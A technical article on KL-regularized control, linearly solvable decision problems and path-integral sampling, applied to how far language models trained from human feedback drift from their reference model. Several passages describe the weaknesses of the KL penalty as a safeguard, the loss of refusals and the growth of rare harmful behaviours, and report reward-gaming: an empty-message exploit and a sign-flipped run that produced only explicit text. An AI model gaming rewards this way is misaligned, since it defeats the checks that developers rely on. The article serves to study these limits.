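# KL-regularized control and how far an aligned language model can drift from its reference model

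## Reference policies, KL divergence and four meanings of drift

KL-regularized control is the problem of maximizing reward minus a penalty for departing from a default behavior. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an information-theoretic measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Control theorists studied the problem in the 2000s and found a class of cases they could solve exactly. Developers of language models later faced the same problem. They train a model to write text that scores well with people or an automatic checker, and many of them penalize the model for moving away from the one it started as. If the starting model was acceptable, how far the trained model can move from it matters a good deal.

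### A language model as a policy

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work). Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a special one that ends the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) accordingly defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings.

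In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation can be the text so far and the action the next token, or the situation can be the prompt x, the text a user supplies, and the action the entire output y. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the second view as the usual one in training from human feedback, because the reward is given once, for the complete output. Below, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained answers prompt x with output y.

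The reward r(x, y) measures how good the output is. It may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people picked the best of four outputs, and the reward model was trained to predict their picks.

The last ingredient is the reference policy, written ρ here: a frozen copy of some earlier model, usually one that has already learned from example answers to follow instructions. Training then aims to maximise the regularized objective

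J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ ρ(·|x) ) ]

where E averages over prompts x from the training set and outputs y from π. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the field, give the same formula. The weight β is a price, in units of reward per nat (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). Ziegler's team rescaled rewards so that the reference policy's own outputs had a standard deviation of 1, and set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles. At that price ten nats of divergence cost as much as one standard deviation of reward. For summaries of Reddit posts they used 0.03, and one standard deviation paid for about 33 nats. The best policy under this objective is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the total rescaled to 1.

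### Where the penalty came from

When β is zero, the objective is just expected reward, which is an average of the rewards of individual outputs weighted by their probabilities. The optimal policy puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, so it gives the same answer to a prompt every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It is a problem because the highest-scoring text may not be the best text. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 for positive sentiment without a penalty, two different samples both began with an exclamation mark and then "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

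The penalty itself is older than that experiment. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, had a recurrent neural network that had learned melodies from data, and wanted it to obey some rules of music theory without losing what it had learned. They kept a fixed copy of the network, treated it as a "prior policy", and charged the new policy for its KL divergence from the copy. They took the idea from control theory, citing Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen. (Their formula divides the reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the divergence, so c plays the part of β.)

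Ziegler's team extended the method to a large pretrained language model, to stop it "drifting" too far from where it began. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it keeps outputs varied, it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's judgements are valid, and, in their style tasks, it had to keep the text coherent and on topic because the human judges looked only at style. Runs with the same β sometimes finished at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they fixed a target divergence and let a simple controller adjust β by up to 2% a step. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, on continuations of 24 tokens. The penalty then became standard, though Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that several 2026 training recipes leave it out.

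### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the log of how many times more likely each output is under P than under Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical.

The order of the two distributions matters. The penalty in the regularized objective is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ ρ), which averages over outputs of the trained policy. The forward KL divergence, KL(ρ ‖ π), averages over outputs of the reference. Take a prompt with only two possible outcomes, in which the model answers or refuses. If the reference refuses 1% of the time and the trained policy refuses half the time, then

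reverse: 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats

forward: 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

The gap widens at the extremes:

| Reference refuses | Trained policy refuses | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 100% | 4.61 | infinite |
| 1% | 0% | 0.01 | infinite |
| 0% | 1% | infinite | 0.01 |

When the set of outputs is finite, reverse KL is infinite if and only if the trained policy sometimes produces an output that the reference never does. Forward KL is infinite when the trained policy never produces an output that the reference sometimes does. Training uses reverse KL, so it penalizes new behaviour heavily and lost behaviour very little. In the third row, the policy has stopped refusing altogether, and reverse KL is only a hundredth of a nat. If that 1% of refusals was the part worth keeping,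 the penalty offers almost no protection.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, count the infinite KL in the last row as an advantage over other measures, because an outcome that is impossible under the reference stays impossible under any policy at finite reverse KL from it. This safety property rules out very little for a neural language model. The model's last step, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities that are all greater than zero, so every string of tokens has some probability. Moving all the probability onto a single output y therefore gives a reverse KL of log(1/ρ(y)) nats, which may be large but is finite.

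Writers disagree over which direction is "reverse". Lambert uses the word as above, while Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use it for KL(ρ ‖ π). KL divergence is also sometimes called "KL distance", but unlike with distances, two distributions can each have a small divergence from a third and still have an infinite divergence between them. Suppose a trusted human never does some bad thing, and a model that imitates the human does it 1% of the time. The divergence of the human from the model is about 0.01 nats, and a trained policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it. Yet the divergence of that policy from the human is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the two finite divergences are. A small divergence from a reference policy therefore doesn't show that a trained policy is close to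 the people whose writing the reference learned from.

### From tokens to whole outputs

The penalty concerns whole outputs, but a model chooses one token at a time. The chain rule connects the two. Write yₜ for the token at position t and sₜ for everything before it, prompt included. Since the probability of an output is a product over its tokens, the log of a ratio of such probabilities is a sum:

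log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ|sₜ) / ρ(yₜ|sₜ) )

Now average both sides over outputs drawn from π. The left side becomes the reverse KL divergence for the prompt. On the right, take each term in two steps. Hold sₜ fixed and average over the next token, which gives the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at sₜ. Then average over the prefixes sₜ that π produces. The result is

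KL( π(·|x) ‖ ρ(·|x) ) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ ρ(·|sₜ) ) ]

The divergence for the whole output is the expected sum of the per-token divergences. This also holds for outputs of different lengths if we treat both models as repeating the end token forever once it appears, because the extra terms are then all zero. The prefixes in the formula come from the trained policy, so an early token affects the divergences at all later positions.

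A divergence of 0.001 nats per token is hard to notice at any single position, but it adds up to 10 nats over an output of 10,000 tokens. If the new policy is the reference restricted to a kind of output that the reference produces with probability p, each such output becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is exactly log(1/p). Ten nats corresponds to p = 1/22,026, so a divergence of that size allows a policy to always produce a kind of output that its reference produces once in 22,026 samples.

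Cohen's team trained a model under such limits. It played the teacher in a 256-token chat with the Mixtral base model as the student, and it was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The network's design capped the total KL divergence per chat. With a cap of 20 nats, an average of under 0.08 per token, the teacher learned to send empty messages, because the student then sent empty replies too, and an empty reply scored as neutral, half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, it did this some of the time. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains a run of silent turns, the reference model assigns high probability to more silence, and staying silent adds almost no KL divergence.

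When chats were longer but the total budget was unchanged, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. The paper recommends that practitioners consider total divergence rather than the per-token figure. The chain rule supports this, since the expected per-token divergences sum to the total.

### Four things "drift" can mean

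When people say that a penalty limits drift, they may mean any of four quantities. A guarantee about one can provide little assurance about another.

**Average KL on the training prompts.** The objective penalizes this quantity, and Amini and colleagues note that researchers also report an average over a collection of prompts. A limit on this average (an average-KL bound) still allows large departures on a few prompts. For example, the average is 1 nat if the KL is zero on 99% of prompts and 100 nats on the remaining 1%.

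**The largest probability ratio.** A ratio bound says that no output is more than M times likelier under π than under ρ. This is a much stronger limit than a bound on KL divergence. KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so a ratio bound of M keeps it at most log M, but a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio. Suppose the reference produces some output once in a billion samples, the trained policy produces it once in a thousand, and the relative probabilities of all other outputs are unchanged. The ratio is a million, but the reverse KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats. The "coverage" conditions of learning theory fall between these two kinds of limit. Raheja and Pochhi's version limits the average ratio between a policy and the distribution that supplied the data.

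Someone responsible for a deployed model usually cares about **the probability of a named behaviour**, such as producing insults or working instructions for a weapon. A ratio bound applies directly to such a class of outputs. If the reference produces the class with probability p, the trained policy produces it with probability at most M·p. A KL limit gives a much weaker guarantee. Grouping all outputs into two outcomes, inside the class and outside it, never increases KL divergence, so the two-outcome formula gives the worst case for a given limit. If the reference produces a behaviour with probability one in a million and the KL limit is 1 nat, the trained policy could produce it with probability of about 9.5%.

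Ziegler's team saw by accident how a behaviour can take over while the text stays fluent. A coding error reversed the signs of the reward and the KL penalty in such a way that the model sought the lowest-rated text while the penalty still kept its output in natural language. The instructions had told the human judges to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until the run was over.

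**Behaviour on prompts outside training.** The objective averages the KL penalty over training prompts, so it does not penalize changes on other prompts. Training still changes the answers to those prompts, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. These changes can be large, for better or worse. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate city streets using absolute directions (north, east) and were then tested on relative ones (left, right). Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the relative version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training on worked examples lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%. Even an accurate KL measurement on the training prompts does not limit how much behaviour can change on other prompts.

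## Linearly solvable decision problems and the desirability function

A language model picks its tokens one after another, and each pick changes which prefixes can come next. Control theorists meet the same difficulty in steering a car or a robot arm, since an action that looks cheap now can lead somewhere expensive. Their standard model is the Markov decision process. A system moves between states, and the cost and the odds of each move depend only on the current state and the action taken there. Write v(x) for the cost-to-go, the lowest expected total cost from state x onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation

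v(x) = min over actions a { cost(x, a) + E[ v(x′) ] }

where x′ is the next state. The unknown v stands on both sides, with a minimum in between, so a general-purpose algorithm has to compare the actions at every state, update v, and go round again many times. Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, described a class of problems in which the minimum can be worked out on paper. What remains is a linear equation.

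### A controller that pays to change the odds

The system has a finite set of states. Without control, it moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′|x), and these probabilities are called the passive dynamics. Each state also has a cost q(x), where q can be any function.

In an ordinary decision process, the controller picks from a list of actions such as "go left", and each action implies some distribution over next states. Todorov's controller has no list. It picks the distribution u(·|x) directly, and pays for any departure from p:

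cost(x, u) = q(x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) )

This is the regularized objective from language-model training, divided by −β. The passive dynamics correspond to the reference policy, and q is the negative reward divided by β. Costs below are therefore in nats.

Todorov interprets the control cost as a payment. The system follows p by default but can be paid to follow u instead. Before each move, the controller sets a price of log(u/p) for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs (or collects, if the price is negative). The KL divergence is the expected payment.

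*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives a coin toss as the smallest example. Heads costs 1, tails costs 0, and the passive coin is fair. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time costs log 2, about 0.69, all of it control cost. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total expected cost of 0.38.

### Why the minimum disappears

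At state x, the controller has to minimise

q(x) + Σ u(x′) log( u(x′) / p(x′|x) ) + Σ u(x′) v(x′)

over all distributions u. Define z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability function because it is large where the cost-to-go is small. Then v(x′) = −log z(x′), and the two sums merge into one:

Σ u(x′) log( u(x′) / [ p(x′|x) z(x′) ] )

This looks like a KL divergence between u and the product p·z, except that p·z doesn't sum to 1. Let G(x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′), the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing p·z by G(x) makes it a proper distribution, and the correction comes out of the logarithm as a separate term. The whole expression becomes

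q(x) − log G(x) + KL( u ‖ p·z / G(x) )

Only the last term depends on u, and it is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best u is

u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / G(x)

With that choice the last term vanishes and the Bellman equation reads v(x) = q(x) − log G(x). Changing signs and exponentiating gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

The derivation involves no approximation. The location of the minimum is known in advance, so no search is needed, and exponentiating removes the logarithm that the minimisation leaves. For a single decision, u* is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β), which is called the tilted policy.

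The central identity is min_u {KL(u‖p) + E_u[v]} = −log E_p[exp(−v)]. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, note that statisticians had already used it to characterise Bayesian posteriors. A similar exponential trick for continuous-time control had been known for over 30 years as "a curious mathematical fact" that nobody used to solve control problems. Hilbert Kappen applied it in continuous time independently of Todorov.

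Repeatedly substituting the linear equation into itself shows that z is the average of exp(−total state cost along the path) over all the paths the system might take if nobody steered it. A state with many low-cost routes to the goal therefore has a higher z than a state with a single route of the same length. Todorov describes this as a built-in preference for error tolerance.

### A worked example

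A first-exit problem ends when the system first reaches a terminal state, where it incurs a final cost. The final costs fix z at the terminal states, which leaves one linear equation for each of the other states.

Suppose a walker stands on one of four squares in a row, A, B, C and D. The walk ends at A, which costs nothing, or at D, which costs log 10 (about 2.30). Each visit to B or C costs log 2 (about 0.69). The passive walker tosses a fair coin to go left or right. These costs make the exponentials simple: z is 1 at A and 0.1 at D, and exp(−q) is ½ at B and C. So

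z(B) = ½ · ( ½ · 1 + ½ · z(C) )

z(C) = ½ · ( ½ · z(B) + ½ · 0.1 )

Two equations in two unknowns give z(B) = 0.273 and z(C) = 0.093. Everything else follows from these two numbers:

| Start | Desirability z | Cost-to-go v | Cost if nobody steers | Chance of stepping left | Chance of ending at D, unsteered | Chance of ending at D, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.273 | 1.30 | 2.15 | 91% | 33% | 2.4% |
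| C | 0.093 | 2.37 | 2.92 | 73% | 67% | 29% |

The optimal walker at C still steps into D 27% of the time. Avoiding D for certain would incur a KL penalty of log 2 at every visit to C, which is more than that certainty is worth.

Finite-horizon problems, which stop after a set number of steps, are easier still. Each time step has its own desirability function, and

z_t(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) z_{t+1}(x′)

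so the calculation starts from the final costs and works backwards, with no simultaneous equations to solve.

Policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary decision processes, also solves linear systems, but each one only evaluates a single candidate policy, which the method then improves before solving the next. Todorov estimates that solving the new formulation takes as much work as half a step of policy iteration. He also used it to find shortest paths on a map of 190,914 internet routers, assigning a cost of 40 to every step taken before reaching the destination. This is much larger than the control cost, which at any step can't exceed −log of the smallest passive probability. Rounding v/40 down to a whole number gave every path length correctly, about five times faster than dynamic programming.

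### Systems that never stop

A thermostat or a power grid has no terminal state, and its total cost grows without limit. The usual goal is then the lowest average cost per step, c. The same minimisation gives

exp(−c) · z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

Multiplying the row for each state x in the matrix of passive probabilities by exp(−q(x)) gives a new matrix. In the equation, this matrix only rescales the vector z, so z is an eigenvector with eigenvalue exp(−c). The solution is the principal eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue λ, and the optimal average cost is −log λ. This eigenvector can be found by starting from any positive vector and repeatedly multiplying by the matrix and rescaling.

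If the coin is tossed forever, the matrix has rows (0.184, 0.184) for heads and (0.5, 0.5) for tails. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.684, and −log 0.684 is 0.38, the same cost as before. The eigenvector is proportional to (0.37, 1), which gives the 27% chance of heads.

Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014) proved in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost* that a positive eigenvector exists and is unique up to scale if the passive dynamics can reach any state from any other and don't run in a fixed cycle.

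The equation does not become linear in the discounted formulation common in reinforcement learning, which multiplies each later cost by a further factor γ below 1. The right-hand side then averages z raised to the power γ. Todorov found that iterating the equation still converged quickly, but the linear algebra no longer applies.

### Combining solutions

In a first-exit or finite-horizon problem, the final costs enter only through the values of z at the end. Since the equation is linear, solutions can be added. Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, takes several problems with the same passive dynamics, state costs and terminal states, which differ only in their final costs f₁, f₂ and so on. Suppose a new problem has a final cost f with

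exp(−f) = w₁ exp(−f₁) + w₂ exp(−f₂) + …

for some positive weights. Then its desirability function is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … at every state, and its optimal controller is a mixture of the old ones:

u*(·|x) = Σ m_k(x) · u_k*(·|x), with m_k(x) = w_k z_k(x) / Σ w_j z_j(x)

The mixing proportions m vary from state to state, even though the weights w are constant. A component has a larger proportion in states where its own goal is easy to reach.

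The four-square problem can be split into two component problems, one where the walk can end only at A and one where it can end only at D, by making the final cost at the wrong end infinite. At square C, their desirabilities are 0.067 and 0.267, respectively. The original problem has weights 1 and 0.1, so the mixing proportions at C are 0.067 to 0.027, or 5/7 to 2/7. The A-only controller always steps left from C, and the D-only controller steps left one time in 16, so mixing them gives a 5/7 + 2/7 · 1/16 = 73% chance of stepping left, as in the table. The 2/7 is also the chance that a steered walker starting from C ends up at D, because each path's probability under optimal control is proportional to its passive probability times exp(−cost).

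Composition adds exponentials of costs, which limits the tasks it can express. A combined final cost is low wherever any one of its components is low, so the new task means "reach this goal or that one". Requiring both goals means adding their final costs, which multiplies the desirabilities at the end, and composition offers no shortcut for this. In Todorov's simulation of a human arm, mixing the controllers for two distant targets made the hand go to one or the other, and it could switch targets if pushed on the way.

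Even without ready-made components, much of the computation can be reused for new goals. For the walker, z(B) = (4/15) z(A) + (1/15) z(D) for any final costs. The neuroscience paper *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021) builds on this with a matrix that is computed once under the default policy and stays valid when the goals change. A single linear layer of a neural network can produce the new optimal values.

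### What the theory assumes

The controller must be free to choose any distribution over next states that the passive dynamics allow. Dvijotham and Todorov call this the key restriction. They also describe it as a requirement that noise and control be interchangeable, meaning that the controller can bring about anything that could happen by chance, and nothing else. For a drone in gusty wind, if the gusts are part of the passive dynamics, the theory lets the controller bring about a favourable gust at some control cost, which no real drone can do. Todorov regards this restriction as a more serious limitation than the form of the control cost.

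Problems with an ordinary list of actions fall outside this class, but a linearly solvable problem can sometimes approximate them. Todorov approximated a machine-repair problem this way, choosing p and q so that each action in the original problem had the right cost and transition probabilities. The resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy performed 64% worse. He had no theoretical bound on the error.

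The control cost must be the KL divergence from the passive dynamics p, so forcing an outcome x has a control cost of −log p(x). Steering a nearly deterministic system therefore has a very high control cost. The designer can compensate by scaling the state costs up or down, which for a language model means changing β, but can't give one kind of departure a lower control cost than another that is equally improbable.

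Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergences, a family that contains it as a special case. The equation stayed linear, though in a slightly different exponential of v. The change also makes the objective reward or penalize variability in the total cost.

Finally, u must be zero wherever p is zero, because the KL cost would otherwise be infinite. Todorov counts this as a benefit because it prevents the controller from jumping straight to the goal or making physically impossible moves.

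If these conditions hold, the solution is exact, but computing it still requires solving for one unknown per state. Todorov's arm model had about 20 million states, but each could lead to only about 50 others in one step, so the solver finished in under two minutes. Adding dimensions soon makes this impossible. Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014), in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, point to the combinatorial explosion from dividing a robot's continuous state into a grid. For larger robots, they used a compressed model of the state, in which control was only approximate.

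### Costs that are unknown or keep changing

The calculation so far requires knowing p and q in advance. Todorov also gave a learning rule, Z-learning, that needs only samples. The learner watches the unsteered system move from x to x′, observes the state cost q(x), and moves its estimate of z(x) towards exp(−q(x)) times its current estimate of z(x′). The estimates approach the optimal desirabilities even though the system behaves passively throughout. In simulated grid worlds, Z-learning matched Q-learning, the classic method for learning optimal values from experience, on small problems and outperformed it on larger ones. Sampling from a better policy speeds up Z-learning, but the learner must then know the passive probabilities to correct each sample.

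Guan and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the controller knows the passive dynamics but the state costs can change at every step, and it sees each cost only after choosing an action. Regret is the controller's total cost minus that of the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight. They divided time into slowly lengthening phases, and in each phase used the policy that would be optimal for the average of all costs seen in earlier phases. They proved that regret per step shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4+ε) after T steps, for any small ε above zero.

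The proof depends on the optimal policy being insensitive to small errors. Guan's team showed that if the difference between two value functions varies by at most s across states, the next-state distributions they produce are within s²/8 nats of each other at every state. For s = 0.2, the bound is 0.005 nats.

Neu and Gómez (2017), in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, used the same smoothness to justify a simpler strategy called following the leader, which recomputes the optimal policy at every step from the average of all past costs. This strategy fails badly in some other learning problems because the optimal policy can keep switching. Here the policy changes at step t by at most a constant times 1/t, so total regret grows no faster than log² T, where the earlier bound was about T^(3/4). For a million steps, ignoring constants, the two bounds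 are about 191 and 31,623.

However, the regret bound that Neu and Gómez write out contains the cube of the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the system. With a mixing time of ten steps and a million steps of control, the bound comes to about 590,000. State costs are at most 1 per step, so even a controller that did nothing would have a regret of at most a million. The guarantee is strong only over very long runs, although Neu and Gómez expect that better constants are possible and the algorithm may do much better than its bound. Both results also require costs that don't change in response to the states the controller visits. If they do, no algorithm can stop regret from growing in proportion to time.

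## Path-integral control: the solution in continuous time and the cost of sampling it

Kappen's version of the theory keeps space and time continuous, so it avoids the grids that become too large for complicated robots. It finds the optimal control by averaging over simulated paths. The sampling is now the difficult part, because the number of paths needed grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence between the optimal behaviour and the passive dynamics.

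### A quadratic control cost is a KL divergence

Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, considers a system whose position x changes over a short time dt by

dx = b(x, t) dt + u dt + dξ

Here b is the drift, which is how the system moves by itself, u is the control, and dξ is a random Gaussian kick with mean zero and variance ν·dt. The control enters where the noise does. The controller wants to minimise

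E[ φ(final x) + ∫ ( V(x, t) + ½ku² ) dt ]

The drift b, the running cost V and the final cost φ can be any functions, but the control cost must be quadratic in the control, so doubling the control quadruples this cost.

This formula contains no KL divergence. Girsanov's theorem, a result about how the probabilities of random paths change when the drift changes, supplies one. Over one short step, the unsteered system moves by a Gaussian amount with mean b·dt, and the steered system by a Gaussian amount with mean (b + u)·dt. Both have variance ν·dt. For the step that the steered system actually takes, the log of the ratio of the two probabilities is

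u·dξ/ν + u²·dt/(2ν)

According to the theorem, the log ratio for a whole path is the integral of these terms. The kicks average to zero, so averaging over steered paths gives

KL(steered ‖ unsteered) = E[ ∫ u²/(2ν) dt ]

The control cost is therefore β times the KL divergence, with β = kν. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits Theodorou and Todorov with using the theorem in 2012 to connect Kappen's problem to linearly solvable decision problems.

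Todorov's controller can choose any distribution over next states, while Kappen's can change only the drift. In continuous time, this restriction rules out no controller with finite KL divergence. The fluctuations of a continuous path determine ν, the size of the noise, exactly. A controller that changed ν would therefore produce paths that the uncontrolled system never produces, and its KL divergence would be infinite.

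When x has several dimensions, the match between cost and noise becomes a real restriction. Let B be the matrix that turns control into motion and K the matrix of control costs. Kappen requires

noise covariance = β · B K⁻¹ Bᵀ

for a single number β. Control must then be expensive in directions with little noise, and a direction with no noise allows no control at all. Some physical systems meet the condition naturally. If a motor and random gusts both act on an object as forces, both change its velocity directly and its position only through the velocity. A robot with a cheap, precise motor on one joint and an expensive, shaky one on another doesn't meet it. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2018), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, recast control as KL minimisation without this condition, but their version has no closed-form solution. In language-model training the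 condition holds automatically, because the developer charges for KL divergence directly and picks β.

### The linear equation and its solution

Let J(x, t) be the cost-to-go. In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which in one dimension reads

−∂J/∂t = min over u { V + ½ku² + (b + u)·∂J/∂x + ½ν·∂²J/∂x² }

The minimum is at u = −(1/k)·∂J/∂x. Putting this back leaves a term with the square of the slope, −(1/2k)(∂J/∂x)², which makes the equation nonlinear. Now substitute J = −β log z, where z is the desirability function. The squared slope becomes −(β²/2k)(∂z/∂x)²/z², and the second derivative of the logarithm contributes +(βν/2)(∂z/∂x)²/z². These cancel exactly when β = kν, the same condition as before. What remains is linear:

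∂z/∂t = (V/β)·z − b·∂z/∂x − ½ν·∂²z/∂x²

The optimal control is u* = ν·∂(log z)/∂x, a push towards higher desirability. The solution has the same reading as in the discrete case:

z(x, t) = average over unsteered paths from x of exp( −(φ + ∫V dt)/β )

This average over all paths is called the "path integral", a term from quantum mechanics, where Schrödinger used a similar logarithmic substitution. Kappen also describes z as the result of a simulation in which the system runs unsteered and each path is deleted with probability V·dt/β in each time step dt. The average of exp(−φ/β) over all the paths, counting deleted ones as zero, is z.

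### The free-energy inequality

The identity behind the discrete solution also holds for whole paths, and it gives the same result without any differential equation. Write S for a path's total state cost, ρ for the unsteered distribution over paths and π for any other. Then

E_π[S] + β·KL(π ‖ ρ) ≥ −β log E_ρ[ exp(−S/β) ]

To prove it, we rewrite the average on the right as an average over π of exp(−S/β)·ρ/π. The log of an average is at least the average of the log (Jensen's inequality), and expanding that log gives the left side. The right side, which physicists call a free energy, doesn't depend on π, so it is a lower bound on the cost of every controller. The two sides are equal when π is proportional to ρ·exp(−S/β), which is the tilted policy applied to whole paths. With rewards instead of costs, the signs flip, so no policy's regularized objective can exceed β log E_ρ[exp(r/β)].

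Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used this inequality to drive a one-fifth-scale car fast around a dirt track. Their controller sends a sequence of steering and throttle commands with Gaussian errors and can set only their means. The resulting Gaussian distribution generally can't reach the bound, so the controller computes the means that bring it closest to the optimal distribution, and updates them 40 times a second. Their tests covered more than 1,700 laps.

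### A worked example

A particle starts at 0 and moves for one unit of time with no drift and ν = 1, which is standard Brownian motion. At the end it earns a reward of a times its position x, so the reward has no upper or lower limit. Without steering, its position after the remaining time 1 − t is Gaussian with variance 1 − t, and the average of exp(ax/β) has a standard formula:

z(x, t) = exp( ax/β + a²(1 − t)/(2β²) )

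The slope of log z is a/β everywhere, so the best control is the constant a/β. Girsanov's formula gives a KL divergence of a²/(2β²).

For a = 1 and β = 0.5, the push is 2 and the KL divergence is 2 nats. The particle ends at 2 on average, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.5 · 2 = 1 leaves a net value of 1. The free-energy bound, β log z at the start, is also 1. A constant push of c has a net value of c − c²/4, so a push of 1 or 3 would give only 0.75.

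The steered endpoint has the same spread as the unsteered one, but its mean is higher by 2. The ratio of the steered density to the unsteered density at x is exp(2x − 2), which grows without limit as x increases. Steering makes an endpoint near 4 about 400 times as likely. When rewards are unbounded, this ratio has no upper bound, even for an exact optimum with a modest KL divergence.

### Estimating the control from samples

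To estimate z from its formula, we can simulate many unsteered paths, give each the weight exp(−S/β), and average the weights. The control is the weighted average of the same paths' first random kicks. If the paths that began with a kick to the left turned out well, the controller should push left.

Kappen tested this on a particle that has to pass through one of two gaps in a barrier and finish near zero. Most unsteered paths hit the barrier and contribute nothing, so he used 100,000 paths for each starting position. He then worked out the best noise-free route through each gap, sampled noisy paths around those routes, and corrected the weights for the change of drift. This gave much better estimates with 100 paths.

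Importance sampling draws samples from one distribution and reweights them towards another. Kappen and Ruiz (2015), in *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference*, proved that any control can generate the samples if the weights include the Girsanov correction. The weights vary less as the sampling control approaches the optimal one. At the optimum, every path has the same weight, so a single path gives z exactly. Finding an efficient sampler is thus as hard as finding the optimal control. Practical methods alternate between sampling paths and estimating the control, using each estimate to draw the next batch.

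### How many samples it takes

Suppose a task has infinite cost unless an event with probability p under the reference happens. The tilted policy is then the reference conditioned on that event, and its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/p). Seeing the event once takes about 1/p, or exp(KL), unsteered samples.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that this holds much more generally. Let L be the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. With the tilted policy as target and the reference policy as sampler, L is the same reverse KL divergence that the objective penalizes. If the number of samples is exp(L + t), the average error is at most

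e^(−t/4) + 2·√P( log weight > L + t/2 )

times the root-mean-square size of the quantity being estimated. Here "weight" is the target probability divided by the sampling probability, and P refers to draws from the target. With only exp(L − t) samples, the estimate fails in the worst case. That case is the constant function 1, and estimating its average amounts to estimating z. With too few samples the estimate of z is very likely too low, which makes the task look costlier than it is.

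The rule is accurate only up to the typical fluctuation of the log weight. In the Brownian example, the log weight has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the rule's estimate of seven samples could be too high or too low by a factor of seven. The rule becomes more informative as the divergence grows. For a Gaussian shift of 20 nats, it gives 485 million samples, with an uncertainty factor of about 560 in either direction.

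Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) showed in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that an estimate of a small probability converges if and only if the weight of a draw from the target, divided by the number of samples, tends to zero. When the log weight is Gaussian, exp(KL) samples are slightly too few, and the number must exceed exp(KL) by more than the fluctuations in the weight.

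An older approach sets the sample size from the variance of the weights, which can greatly overestimate the number of samples needed. To reweight 100 tosses of a fair coin into 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, Chatterjee and Diaconis's formulas give about 10¹⁶ samples by the KL rule and 3 × 10²¹ by the variance rule. They also warn against judging convergence by the variance within the sample, because a sample that has missed all the rare, heavily weighted paths can have even weights and appear to have converged. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size based on KL divergence, which divides the number of samples by the exponential of the weights' divergence from uniform. This diagnostic also uses only the weights in the sample, so it can't detect paths that never appeared.

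### What breaks as the noise vanishes

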